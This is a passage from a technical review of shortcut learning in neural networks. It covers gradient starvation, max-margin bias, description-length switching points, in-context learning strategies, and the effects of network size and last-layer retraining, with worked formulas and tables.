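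They tested that idea on the waterbirds and landbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, networks made many more mistakes on birds on the wrong background, and this increase was far larger than the Bayes-optimal classifier's. Networks got more of these birds right when the researchers enlarged the bird, blanked out parts of the background or removed the background's colour. But the training sets contained only about 800 to 1,200 images, and the Bayes-optimal classifier needs no data to learn what a waterbird looks like. Some of the gap may arise because it is hard to learn what birds look like from so few images.

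### Why ReLU units make a difference

Hermann and colleagues also looked for a mathematical explanation of the difference between linear and ReLU networks. Training a very wide network is nearly equivalent to kernel regression, a method that predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training examples. The function that measures similarity, called the kernel, depends on the type of unit. For a linear network, it is the ordinary dot product. For a ReLU network, it also depends nonlinearly on the angle between the two inputs.

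The researchers then asked how the learned rule changes when someone amplifies one of the cues. If the examples of each class lie close together, a linear network can use only one pattern, a score that rises steadily along the line between the two class centres. Amplifying a cue changes the size of the score but not the pattern. The ReLU kernel adds a second, curved pattern. Amplification strengthens the two patterns by different amounts, which changes their mixture and therefore the shape of the rule.

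The shape is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product a·μ, where a is the cue's amplification and μ is the distance of its class centres from zero, which grows with predictivity. If two cues are equally predictive, the shape is always more sensitive to the more amplified one. If their predictivities are 0.90 and 0.85, the shape is more sensitive to the less predictive cue once that cue's amplification exceeds about 1.24 times the other's.

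The proof replaces the ReLU kernel with a simpler approximation and assumes very tightly clustered classes. The difference between the cues first appears in the ninth derivative, which suggests a weak effect, so the theorem is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size. The theorem also compares a network with the same network after rescaling, not with the Bayes-optimal classifier. The evidence that real networks rely too much on available cues comes from the experiments.

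### Why the better cue may not catch up

An early preference for the easier cue can last, partly because examples the network already predicts well contribute less to further learning. Let m be the margin of an example, meaning the network's score for the right label, which is negative when the answer is wrong. With two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example's effect on the parameters is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This is 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once the shortcut alone gives an example a margin of 5, the example contributes about 1/75 as much to learning anything else as it did at a margin of 0.

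*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation in a setting where cues that appear in most examples slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with points on a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, a network with 500 hidden units used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, penalties on the weights and other architectures didn't change this.

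But gradient starvation is weaker for examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, because their loss stays high and they keep contributing to the gradient. The network should learn the core cue from these minority examples, unless it can fit them in some other way.

### Passing over a perfect cue

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied the hardest case for the rational view, in which the core cue completely determines the label. The shortcut then adds no information, so the Bayes-optimal classifier ignores it. They argue that many real tasks are like this. For example, hair colour determines whether the person in a photograph is blond.

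In their simplest experiment, each input consists of 300 numbers. One is the core cue, which equals the label (+1 or −1). Another is the shortcut, which is ten times as large and has the same sign as the label in 90 per cent of the training examples. The rest are random noise. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples and tested it on data in which the shortcut had the right sign only 10 per cent of the time. The model classified every training example correctly but fewer than 40 per cent of the test examples. A model that used only the core cue would have classified all of both sets correctly.

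The model was right on about 90 per cent of new examples where the shortcut pointed to the right label, and on about 30 per cent of those where it didn't. Its accuracy on new data from the training distribution would therefore be about 84 per cent, so even an ordinary i.i.d. test would have exposed the problem. The model had memorized the minority examples in the training set by giving weight to the noise in them.

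Shah and colleagues' notion of simplicity can't explain this, because both cues are linear. Puli and colleagues attribute it to how gradient descent selects among rules that fit the training data. When a linear model can classify all the training examples correctly, gradient descent on the usual loss gradually brings the relative sizes of the weights closer to those of the max-margin solution. This is the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1.

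The researchers prove that this solution relies more on the shortcut than on the core cue if there are few enough minority examples, enough noise dimensions and a large enough shortcut. The proof also covers some models with fewer parameters than examples. It is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks have little shortcut bias, because their inputs contained only the two cues, with no separate noise that a linear network could use to memorize the exceptions.

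### How the shortcut saves weight

A simplified example, not meant to model any experiment, shows where the saving comes from. The core cue equals the label, so it has scale 1. The shortcut has scale B, and its sign matches the label's in all but n minority examples. Each minority example also contains noise of squared length M in a direction unique to that example, while the majority examples contain no noise.

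Suppose the model gets a margin of c from the core cue on every example, and a margin of s from the shortcut on the majority examples. The weight on the core cue is then c, and the weight on the shortcut is only s/B, because the shortcut is B times as large. Majority examples need c + s = 1. On minority examples the shortcut counts against the right answer, so the two cues together give c − s = 1 − 2s. The model has to make up the missing 2s from each example's own noise, which adds 4s²/M to the sum of squared weights. The total is

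(1 − s)² + s²/B² + 4ns²/M = (1 − s)² + ks², where k = 1/B² + 4n/M.

It is smallest at s = 1/(1 + k), which is also the share of the majority examples' margin that comes from the shortcut. The shortcut therefore supplies more than half of that margin when k is below 1. The table gives some values for B = 10 and M = 100.

| Minority examples (n) | k | Share of margin from the shortcut | Sum of squared weights | Margin on a new minority example |
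|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 83% | 0.17 | −0.65 |
| 20 | 0.81 | 55% | 0.45 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 1.21 | 45% | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 100 | 4.01 | 20% | 0.80 | +0.60 |

A model that used only the core cue would have a sum of 1, more than any in the table, and a margin of 1 on every example, old or new. The ideal prediction is the same in all four rows, since the core cue always gives the right label. However, the smallest-weight model gets new minority examples wrong when it is trained on 20 of them, because the noise in the new ones lies in directions absent from the training data, but it gets them right when it is trained on 30. The number of majority examples doesn't matter, because they differ only in their label.

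The formula isn't suitable for predicting results on real data. Puli and colleagues' experiment had about 100 minority examples and 298 noise dimensions. With those numbers, k would be about 1.35 and the formula would predict slightly more reliance on the core cue, but their trained model relied more on the shortcut. Among other things, the illustration leaves out the noise in the majority examples and the overlap between noise directions.

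### Is a small weight a rational reason?

Lieder and Griffiths require a rational explanation to count only resources that the learner really uses. A weight of 0.1 takes as much memory and computation as a weight of 1, so the shortcut saves neither. The size of the weight also depends on the units. If the designers divided the shortcut by ten before training, B would be 1, k would always be above 1, and the shortcut could never dominate, even though the data would contain the same information.

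The preference for small weights can still be defended as a prior, because penalizing squared weights is equivalent to expecting, before seeing any data, that each weight is probably close to zero. Under that prior, a small weight on a large input is more plausible than a large weight on a small input. This may be a reasonable assumption across many tasks, and it may partly explain why networks generalize as well as they do.

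When one cue determines the label, however, favoring equal margins does better with the same data. Puli and colleagues prove that a linear model with fewer parameters than examples uses only that cue if it gives every training example the same margin. They therefore changed the loss to discourage very large margins, for example by adding a penalty on the square of the network's output. This penalty comes from the work on gradient starvation.

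They tested the penalty on larger networks and measured accuracy on the group of examples where it was lowest, such as waterbirds on land. The penalty raised this accuracy from 70.8 to 80.5 per cent for birds, from 72.8 to 81.4 per cent for hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and from 60.1 to 69.9 per cent for toxic comments. These are averages of only two runs, and they chose the settings using examples with known groups, but accuracy rose on all three datasets. The ordinary procedure therefore did worse than an available alternative by the finite-sample standard as well as the Bayes-optimal one.

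The optimizer's settings also affect which cue a network uses. Changing the step size and the penalty on weights shifted the ordinary network's lowest group accuracy on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 points. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, argue that computing each step from the whole training set favours the shortcut, whereas the randomness of small batches favours the core cue. Their proof assumes that the network has already formed separate parts for the two cues, but smaller batches did reduce the shortcut bias in their experiment with coloured digits. A choice of cue that changes with the batch size, like one that changes with the random seed, is hard to interpret as a best response to the data.

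Explaining shortcuts by a preference for small weights avoids the complaint that Bowers and Davis made about Bayesian models, because that preference follows from the training procedure and isn't inferred from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. It can also help to forecast which cue a network will use. But calling the shortcut rational on this ground suggests that the learner or its owners benefit from the smaller weights. In this case they only lose accuracy, so it's better to say that the shortcut is easy for gradient descent to learn.

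### A proof for XOR

A network can also miss a perfect cue without memorizing exceptions. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses training in which every step uses new examples, so memorizing old ones doesn't help. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ. The third number is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples, and the rest are noise.

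The core cue has the same structure as position does in the stars and moons example, but here the network can instead use a single number that usually gives the answer directly.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the proof follows its training in two phases. In the first, the network's response to both cues grows exponentially at similar rates, but the initial push toward the shortcut is larger by a factor of about the square root of d, so the network soon relies almost entirely on the shortcut. In the second, most examples already have large margins and contribute little to further learning, which strongly suppresses growth in the response to XOR. This is essentially gradient starvation, proved for a nonlinear network without simplifying how it trains. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority and 0 on the minority, even with enough examples to learn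 XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem requires small initial parameters, large batches and a wide enough hidden layer. Its most important condition is that λ shrinks towards zero faster than 1/log d. A network that relies on the shortcut misclassifies about a fraction λ of the training distribution. Under this condition, ignoring the XOR cue still makes the network depart from the Bayes-optimal classifier, but it barely increases the training loss.

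The result can differ when λ stays fixed. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, some hidden units learned the XOR cue after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

LaBonte and Muthukumar support this with a calculation for an idealized network with one hidden unit. While the XOR cue is still negligible, the margin from the shortcut settles at log((1 − λ)/λ), which is exactly the evidence a Bayesian would draw from a cue with predictivity 1 − λ. The minority examples then make the XOR cue grow at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ) until it overtakes the shortcut. If the XOR cue starts at a size of 0.01, overtaking the shortcut takes nearly five times as long when minority examples make up 1 per cent of the data as when they make up 10 per cent.

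## How the amount of data changes which cue is worth learning

The networks in the last few experiments did not use a perfect cue that they could have learned from the same data. A shortcut is easier to defend when the core cue predicts better but takes more examples to learn, because a small training set may not contain enough evidence to justify the core cue. Description length measures a rule's complexity and its errors in the same unit, so researchers can use it to calculate how many examples a network should need before the core cue becomes the better choice.

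### Rules and mistakes in bits

Suppose Alice and Bob have the same photographs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. With two equally common labels, she can send one bit per photograph. If she first sends Bob a rule that predicts the labels, she can spend fewer bits on the labels themselves. The description length is the sum of the two parts:

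description length = bits for the model + bits for the labels, given the model.

The principle of minimum description length, which goes back to Jorma Rissanen's work in the 1970s, is to choose the model that minimizes the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to describe the data using that model.

The second part is the usual training loss, expressed in bits. If a model gives the right label a probability of q, encoding that label takes log₂(1/q) bits. With a shortcut that is right 90 per cent of the time, Alice needs 0.152 bits for each label the shortcut gets right and 3.322 bits for each one it gets wrong. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469 bits per label.

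For the first part, Alice and Bob need to agree in advance on a code for models. They can't give every model a short description because, as *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) notes, at most 2^k models can have descriptions of k bits or fewer. Choosing a code therefore amounts to choosing a prior that gives a model with an L-bit description a probability of about 2^(−L). The model with the shortest total description is then the most probable one given the labels. Choosing that model is a version of the finite-sample standard, with a prior that favours models with short descriptions.

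### The switching point

With N labels, a model that takes L bits and then c bits per label has a description length of L + cN. A shortcut model and a core model tie when

L_s + c_s N = L_c + c_c N, which gives N = (L_c − L_s) / (c_s − c_c).

The numerator is the extra cost of the core model, and the denominator is what it saves on each label.

Suppose the shortcut model takes 200 bits to describe and is right 90 per cent of the time, so each label takes 0.469 bits to encode. The core model takes 2,000 bits to describe and is right 98 per cent of the time, so each label takes 0.141 bits. The core model needs 1,800 more bits for its description but 0.328 fewer for each label, so it becomes the better choice at about 5,500 labels. If the shortcut model were right only 80 per cent of the time, each label would take 0.722 bits, and the core model would become the better choice at about 3,100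 labels.

A third model takes 20,000 bits because it also uses marks specific to each data source, such as a hospital's metal token. It needs only 0.05 bits per label. Compared with the core model, it takes 18,000 more bits but saves 0.0914 bits per label, so it uses fewer bits in total once there are more than about 197,000 labels.

| Labels | No model, labels listed | Shortcut | Core cue | Core cue and local marks |
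|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 247 | 2,014 | 20,005 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 669 | 2,141 | 20,050 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,890 | 3,414 | 20,500 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 47,100 | 16,100 | 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 469,200 | 143,400 | 70,000 |

With fewer than about 380 labels, Alice does best to list the labels without sending a model, which corresponds to memorizing them. Marty and colleagues call memorization the rational solution when there are so few examples.

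More data from the same places can therefore make a network rely on unreliable cues again. The third model is closer to the Bayes-optimal classifier than the core model is, and it does better as long as the local marks keep their meaning. For use at new hospitals, however, training on 100,000 labels would have been better than training on a million. If designers instead add examples on which the shortcut fails, the shortcut predicts the labels less well overall, and the network switches to the core cue after fewer examples.

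### Measuring the bits in a network

Counting a network's bits by the space needed to store its parameters gives absurd results. The small networks that Marty and colleagues used have about 850,000 parameters, which take up about 27 million bits at 32 bits each. Their whole collection of images has only 280,000 binary labels, which Alice could list in 280,000 bits, so by this count no network would be worth sending.

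Prequential coding, a method that Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied to deep networks, avoids sending parameters:

1. Alice and Bob agree on an architecture, its starting parameters and a training procedure. Both already have the images.
2. Alice sends a first block of labels, coded with the predictions of the untrained network.
3. Both of them train the network on the labels sent so far and end up with identical copies.
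4. Alice codes the next block with the predictions of this better network, and they repeat the last two steps until Bob has every label.

Bob can then train the final network himself. In this way, Blier and Ollivier compressed the labels of a standard set of handwritten digits to 4,100 bits, about 2 per cent of their original size.

Early labels cost more than they would have cost with the final network, and this excess serves as an estimate of the bits for the model:

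L ≈ Σ (loss on label i before training on it − loss of the final network on label i).

On a graph of loss against the number of training examples, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For example, if a network needs 4,000 labeled examples to reach its final loss, and its loss on them averages half a bit above that level, its model takes 2,000 bits to encode. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) describe this area as a simple heuristic in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider it more rigorous to add up the differences between a teacher network's predictions and a student network's.

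### Coloured digits with watermarks

Marty and colleagues tested the switching-point formula on small images of handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether the digit is below 5. The images contain up to three cues. The core cue is the digit's shape. The second is its colour, which is linked to the label in opposite directions in two environments. A red digit means "5 or above" in one and "below 5" in the other. The third is a watermark, which can appear in a column of pixels at the right edge and comes from a bank of random patterns that belongs to one environment.

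In one scenario there are no informative watermarks, and three quarters of the images come from the same environment. Colour gives the right label 75 per cent of the time and shape always does. Encoding each label takes at least 0.81 bits using colour and eventually none using shape, but shape is harder to learn. The formula therefore predicts that networks will rely on colour when the training set is small and on shape when it is large.

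In the other scenario the environments are equally common, so colour alone is useless. The researchers also flip the link between shape and label for 15 per cent of the images, so encoding each label from shape takes at least 0.61 bits on average. The watermark identifies the environment, and therefore what the colour means, so a network that recognizes watermarks can get every label right. But it has to memorize 100 patterns, 50 for each environment. The formula predicts that the network will move from shape to watermarks as the amount of data grows.

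The researchers estimated the model bits for each cue from networks trained on images with all the other cues shuffled. They also allowed for partly trained networks, which have learned only part of a cue and so need fewer bits. They calculated the switching point from these measurements. They then trained new networks on training sets of different sizes with all the cues intact, shuffled one cue at a time in the test images, and measured how much accuracy fell. The observed switching point was the training set size at which shuffling one cue began to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the other.

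The networks moved from colour to shape in the first scenario. In the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes and then switched to the watermark. The researchers varied how predictive the cues were and how many watermarks there were, and across all versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Networks abandoned colour sooner when it was less predictive, and switched to the watermarks sooner when the shapes were noisier. They switched to the watermarks later when there were more of them, as expected if each pattern adds to the model bits. One caption in the paper reports the opposite effect for the number of watermarks, which contradicts both the formula and the main text.

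The forecasts were also roughly right in absolute terms, since the points lay close to the line where predicted and observed sizes are equal. A high correlation alone would not show this, because it could also occur if every forecast were too low by the same factor. The researchers measured how hard each cue was to learn by itself and then forecast what would happen when the cues competed, as one could with the stars and moons, which makes the result stronger evidence than an explanation devised afterward. A network that always kept the first cue that worked would not have shown these switches.

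The theory predicts less accurately near the switching point. It compares models that each use one kind of cue, so its ideal learner drops the old cue completely at a particular dataset size, whereas the real networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues suggest that a hybrid may do better there by the theory's criterion, for instance one that combines a rough version of the digit's shape with some use of colour. That is plausible, since the ideal rule for two imperfect cues usually gives weight to both. Most cues in real photographs are only partly predictive, so there may be no sharp switch to forecast.

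The evidence also comes from fully connected networks with two hidden layers, trained on a task with two labels. The researchers kept the setup simple because estimating the model bits requires training many networks from scratch. They suggest that pretraining on a large and varied collection of other data should reduce the model bits needed for the core cue, so that networks switch to it with less training data, but they did not test this.

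### Urns, lines and labels

Their experiment varied the size of the training set and trained a new network for each size. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, looked for a similar trade-off in the course of training. They studied in-context learning, in which a network learns from examples in its input, as the one trained by Jagadish and colleagues did. Their networks were transformers, the kind behind most language models, and the researchers used three tasks:

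- Each of D urns contains several types of ball in its own proportions. The network sees a series of balls from one urn and predicts the next.
- Each of D linear rules turns a list of numbers into an output, with some noise. The network sees inputs and outputs from one rule and predicts the output for a new input.
- Each of D items has one of two labels. The network sees noisy copies of several items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of them, and has to supply its label.

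In all three, a network can follow Bayes' rule in two ways. The memorizing predictor infers which of the D urns, rules or items from training it is facing. The generalizing predictor assumes only the broader distribution from which the researchers drew them. For the urns, it counts the balls of each type in the series and adds one to each count, which also works for urns that never occurred in training.

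The memorizing predictor has the lower loss on the training distribution because it uses the particular urns in it, but it generally takes more bits because it has to store them. The watermark case involves the same tradeoff between a simpler rule that carries over to new cases and a longer one that fits the training data better.

Wurgaft and colleagues describe the network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors. The weight on the memorizing predictor is the probability that a Bayesian learner would give it after N training steps. Its log odds are

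η = γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK.

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in average loss, and ΔK = log 2 · (K_M^β − K_G^β) is its disadvantage in complexity, where K_M and K_G are the bits needed for the two predictors. Three constants have to be fitted to the network. α allows for networks learning less from each new example than an ideal learner would, β controls how heavily complexity counts, and γ sets the overall weight of the evidence. Each predictor has equal weight when η is zero, or at

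N* = (ΔK / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α)).

If α is 0 and the other two constants are 1, this reduces to the switching-point formula. If α is 0.5, doubling the difference in complexity makes the switch take four times as long.

The researchers fitted the constants on 80 per cent of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, and kept the rest for checking. They repeated this for 72 combinations of task, network size and other settings. Averaged over all 72 sets of results, the formula explained 97 per cent of the variance in the networks' predictions for linear rules. For urns, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and the networks' was 0.97, and for labelled items the two agreed at a rate of 0.92. The method uses the networks' outputs to fit the constants but doesn't require looking at their parameters.

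The formula also predicts that the switch to the memorizing predictor should take disproportionately longer as D grows, because that predictor needs more bits. The researchers tested this by training networks for 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million steps with 512, compared with 100,000 steps in the main experiments. The switching time did rise faster than D, but the last two switches came later than the formula predicted.

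### Where the Bayesian account needed help

The near-perfect fit partly depends on what the researchers chose to compare. They knew both candidate predictors in advance. They also left out the earliest part of training, until a mixture of the two predictors fitted the network well. This is reasonable, since an untrained network follows neither predictor, but it excludes the period in which the account would fail.

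Some tasks have more candidate predictors. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines sequences in which each symbol depends on the previous one, and finds four predictors, two that generalize and two that memorize. When there were few training sequences to tell apart, the networks briefly used a cruder memorizing rule, based on how often each symbol occurs, before they reached the best one. Wurgaft and colleagues expect their method would extend to four predictors without much difficulty.

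With a constant step size, the networks often failed to reach the memorizing predictor, even though the formula implies they eventually should. Reducing the step size over time brought some of them closer. This fix was unreliable. In one setting, it worked with 500 warm-up steps but failed with 5,000.

The generalizing predictor gives up accuracy on the training distribution, so it can be the rational choice only under a prior that favours simpler models. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this, and conclude that in-context learning is approximately Bayesian if the learner is assumed to favour simplicity and to learn slowly from each example. They have good evidence that such a learner behaves like a transformer, but that evidence doesn't show whether the preference for simplicity is reasonable.

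The two predictors may not be separate mechanisms. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes the generalizing solution as a version of the memorizing one that keeps only simple statistics of the training tasks. If so, a network could reach the generalizing solution first because it learns simple statistics first, without anything that corresponds to weighing two hypotheses.

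### Simple, or quickly learned?

Prequential coding estimates how complex a cue is by training the same kind of network whose behaviour it is supposed to explain. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that, by this measure, a simple model is one that a network learns from few examples. The claim that networks prefer simple cues is then almost the same as the claim that they first use the cues they learn quickly.

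This dependence remains in more careful theory. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, prove that, under certain conditions, the average excess in a prequential code is at least the number of bits needed to state the trained parameters. But the code in their proof gives the shortest descriptions to the parameters that the training procedure produces most often, so "simple" there means typical of the procedure. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) also states explicitly that the information it measures depends on the algorithm. According to *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), a complete description of the data would also have to include the learning algorithm, which the usual estimate leaves out.

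Yang and colleagues also found that the excess predicts how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data, with a correlation of 0.92 across 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. This is partly expected, because a prequential code encodes each label before the network has trained on it, so the excess is itself a sum of differences between performance on new and old examples.

If the only evidence that colour is simple is that networks learn it quickly, it is circular to say that they learn it quickly because it is simple. The explanation then has to come from colour's availability, which depends, for instance, on how many pixels it fills or the kind of units in the network.

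The forecast is not circular, because it could have been wrong if a cue were harder or easier to learn when another cue was present. Strong gradient starvation, for example, would have made the observed switches come at larger dataset sizes than those calculated from separate training. In the coloured-digit task, they came at about the calculated sizes, so any such interference must have been small.

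Shah and colleagues found that networks kept relying on a simple cue that could give at most 95 per cent accuracy, although they could quickly learn a perfect cue when it appeared alone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks switch cues where the separate learning curves cross, unless the training sets were too small for the perfect cue to give higher accuracy. Measuring both curves on the same data would show whether they were.

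### Shortest description or best prediction?

The forecast can be stated without any reference to compression. Let ℓ(n) be the average loss on new examples, in bits, of a network that has learned one cue from n labels. A partly trained network that stops at n labels has a description length of

∫₀ⁿ [ℓ(t) − ℓ(n)] dt + Nℓ(n).

The slope of this expression is (N − n) · ℓ′(n). As long as the loss keeps falling, the slope is negative below N and positive above it, so the minimum is at n = N. The description length there is ∫₀ᴺ ℓ(t) dt, the area under the learning curve up to N. The calculation assumes that a network trained on a single cue does equally well when the other cues are present. Under that assumption, the shortest description uses the cue with the smallest total loss up to N.

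A learner that minimized its loss on new examples would instead choose the cue with the lower current loss. If both losses in the worked example start at 1 bit and fall exponentially to their final values, the core cue's loss drops below the shortcut's at about 2,200 labels, but the areas under the two loss curves become equal only at about 4,700. (The earlier figure of 5,500 did not allow for partly trained models.) At 3,000 labels, a network that used the core cue would have a loss of 0.38 bits on new examples, compared with 0.47 for the shortcut, but the shortest description would still use the shortcut.

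The two kinds of rational choice can therefore differ by a factor of two in the amount of data needed before switching to the core cue. The longer wait makes sense under the prior built into the code, because the core model's later gains must first offset its early losses. It makes less sense for owners who only care how the finished network performs. Marty and colleagues compare their networks with the description-length forecast but not with the point where the losses cross. Adding that comparison would take little extra work, since the same learning curves give both numbers. If networks do switch when the two models' cumulative losses are equal, they keep using shortcuts for longer than the best predictions require.

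### What an independent measure would add

Wurgaft and colleagues come closer to an independent measure of each predictor's complexity, which they computed without a transformer. They wrote each predictor as a short computer program, added any data it needs, such as the table of urns, and ran the result through four standard compression tools. They used the size of the smallest compressed file, in bits, as the predictor's complexity.

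Without the exponent β, however, the measure penalized complexity much too heavily, and the researchers had to fit β to the networks' behaviour. In three settings of the labelling task, the measure also failed to capture the networks' strong preference for memorizing when there were few items, because the two programs were about equally long. When the researchers multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five, the formula fitted well. They report this as a limitation, but it is the kind of adjustment that Bowers and Davis complained about.

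A measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on a learner can also show when a model prefers a cue for some reason other than simplicity. In the linear experiment by Puli and colleagues, naming either cue among the 300 numbers takes about 8.2 bits. The core cue was always right, so it saved 0.469 bits per label compared with the shortcut, or 469 bits over the 1,000 training examples. By this count the shortcut was never worth choosing, and the trained model relied on it only because of its size. A prequential estimate from the same kind of model would probably have made the larger cue look simpler, which would have hidden the mistake.

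A measure completely independent of the learner would be no better. The usual ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, but a constant of a few thousand bits would be enough to move every switching point in the worked example. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores how long the program takes to run. Finzi and colleagues point out that a good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no realistic learner can distinguish from chance. If such a program produced the labels, they would have a very short description, but a network could not reasonably be expected to find it.

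A useful measure would therefore account for limits that any practical learner faces, such as computing time, and ignore accidents of one training procedure, such as the units of the inputs. It can be approximated by estimating the model bits with several very different learners and checking whether the cues fall in the same order each time. If they do, "simple" means more than "quickly learned by this network", and the switching point should carry over to an architecture that wasn't used in the measurement. If the order varies, the forecast may still work for the network whose learning curves were used, but it would not be grounds for calling that network's choice of cue rational.

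## Testing whether limited capacity explains shortcuts

A network that is too small to learn the shape of a cow may do best by relying on the grass around it. Researchers can test this explanation directly by making the network larger and checking whether it still relies on the grass. But a network with enough capacity to learn shape could also rely on the grass, either because it hasn't learned shape or because it gives shape too little weight in its final answer.

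In a typical image classifier, the layers before the last turn a photograph into a list of numbers. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to score each label. Researchers can keep the earlier layers fixed and retrain only these weights, using data balanced so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. This can get the classifier to use the core cue instead only if the list already contains that cue.

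| What is wrong | Larger network | Longer training | New last layer, trained on balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is too small for the core cue | helps | doesn't help | doesn't help |
| Training doesn't reach the core cue | need not help | may help, if some examples contradict the shortcut | helps little |
| The last layer gives the core cue too little weight | need not help | may help slowly | helps a lot |

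A larger network may also learn at a different pace, so better performance doesn't prove that the smaller one lacked capacity. If the larger network does worse, limited capacity is unlikely to explain the shortcut.

### Larger networks that make more mistakes

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that overparameterization can make models rely more on spurious correlations. One of their tasks was to tell blond from non-blond people in photographs of celebrities, where only about 1 per cent of the pictures show blond men. They gave the rare groups extra weight in the loss, so that blond men counted as much in total as any other group. With this weighting, a person's sex does not predict hair colour, so a classifier gains little from using it.

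The researchers trained a ten-layer ResNet in widths from 1 to 96. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6 per cent of the test images in its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training image misclassified more than 60 per cent of their worst group, although their average error was lower. For the waterbird and landbird images, the researchers varied the size of a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network. The best small version had a worst-group error of 26.6 per cent, while versions that fitted all the training images had at least 42.4 per cent. The wide networks could have computed the same rule as the narrow ones, so limited capacity does not explain their higher worst-group error.

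The proposed explanation is that a large network can memorize exceptions and a small one can't. Suppose that in a training set of 3,000 examples, the shortcut is wrong on 300 and the core cue is wrong on 16 per cent. A model that relies on the shortcut has to memorize 300 examples, while one that relies on the core cue has to memorize about 480. Giving the shortcut's 300 exceptions extra weight doesn't change these counts, but removing 2,400 of the other examples reduces the core cue's count to about 96 and leaves the shortcut's at 300.

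Sagawa and colleagues prove that a linear model needs larger weights to memorize more examples. The preference for small weights that Puli and colleagues analysed therefore favours the shortcut here too, although the core cue is noisy in this proof and was perfect in Puli's analysis.

In artificial data, larger models did worse only if the shortcut was right often enough and was more informative than the core cue. When the groups were equal in size, large models beat all the small ones. Without the extra weight on rare groups, networks of every size did badly on them.

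Discarding examples also worked on real photographs. A wide network trained on a balanced 3.4 per cent of the celebrity pictures had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the best narrow network trained on all of them. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, choose the examples without knowing the groups. They train one model that exaggerates the shortcut and a second that has to learn what the first leaves unexplained, then use the losses of both to score each example. Ordinary training on the selected tenth of the waterbird data raised worst-group accuracy by 11.33 per cent. When changing the data improves a network without changing its size, that is evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the shortcut.

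### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined what such networks learn about the core cue. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on versions of the bird task that differed in how predictive the background was, then tested it on ordinary images and on images of birds against a plain grey background.

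| Background gives the right label in training | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| always | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The top row shows that the architecture has enough capacity for the task. More surprisingly, the network in the bottom row recognized birds almost perfectly once the background was removed, even though it never saw a waterbird on land in the bird task and got most of the images in its worst group wrong.

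Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer and trained a new one on a small balanced set. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent for birds and from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent for hair colour. It also rose on two language tasks, from 65.9 to 74.7 per cent for judging whether one sentence follows from another and from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent for spotting toxic comments.

Average accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training data, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent for birds and from 95.3 to 91.3 per cent for hair colour. The small size of the balanced set may explain some of this drop. But the old weights did suit the training distribution better, so at least part of the apparent neglect of the core cue may result from minimising the training loss.

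The ResNet-50 may have learned its bird features from ImageNet, so the researchers also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture below. When the digit always indicated the right label in training, accuracy was zero on images whose halves indicated different labels. A linear classifier could still identify the lower picture from the network's last convolutional layer if that picture was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not reliably if it was a car or truck, the pictures that Shah and colleagues had used. When the digit indicated the wrong label for just 1 per cent of the training images, the classifier could identify cars and trucks too.

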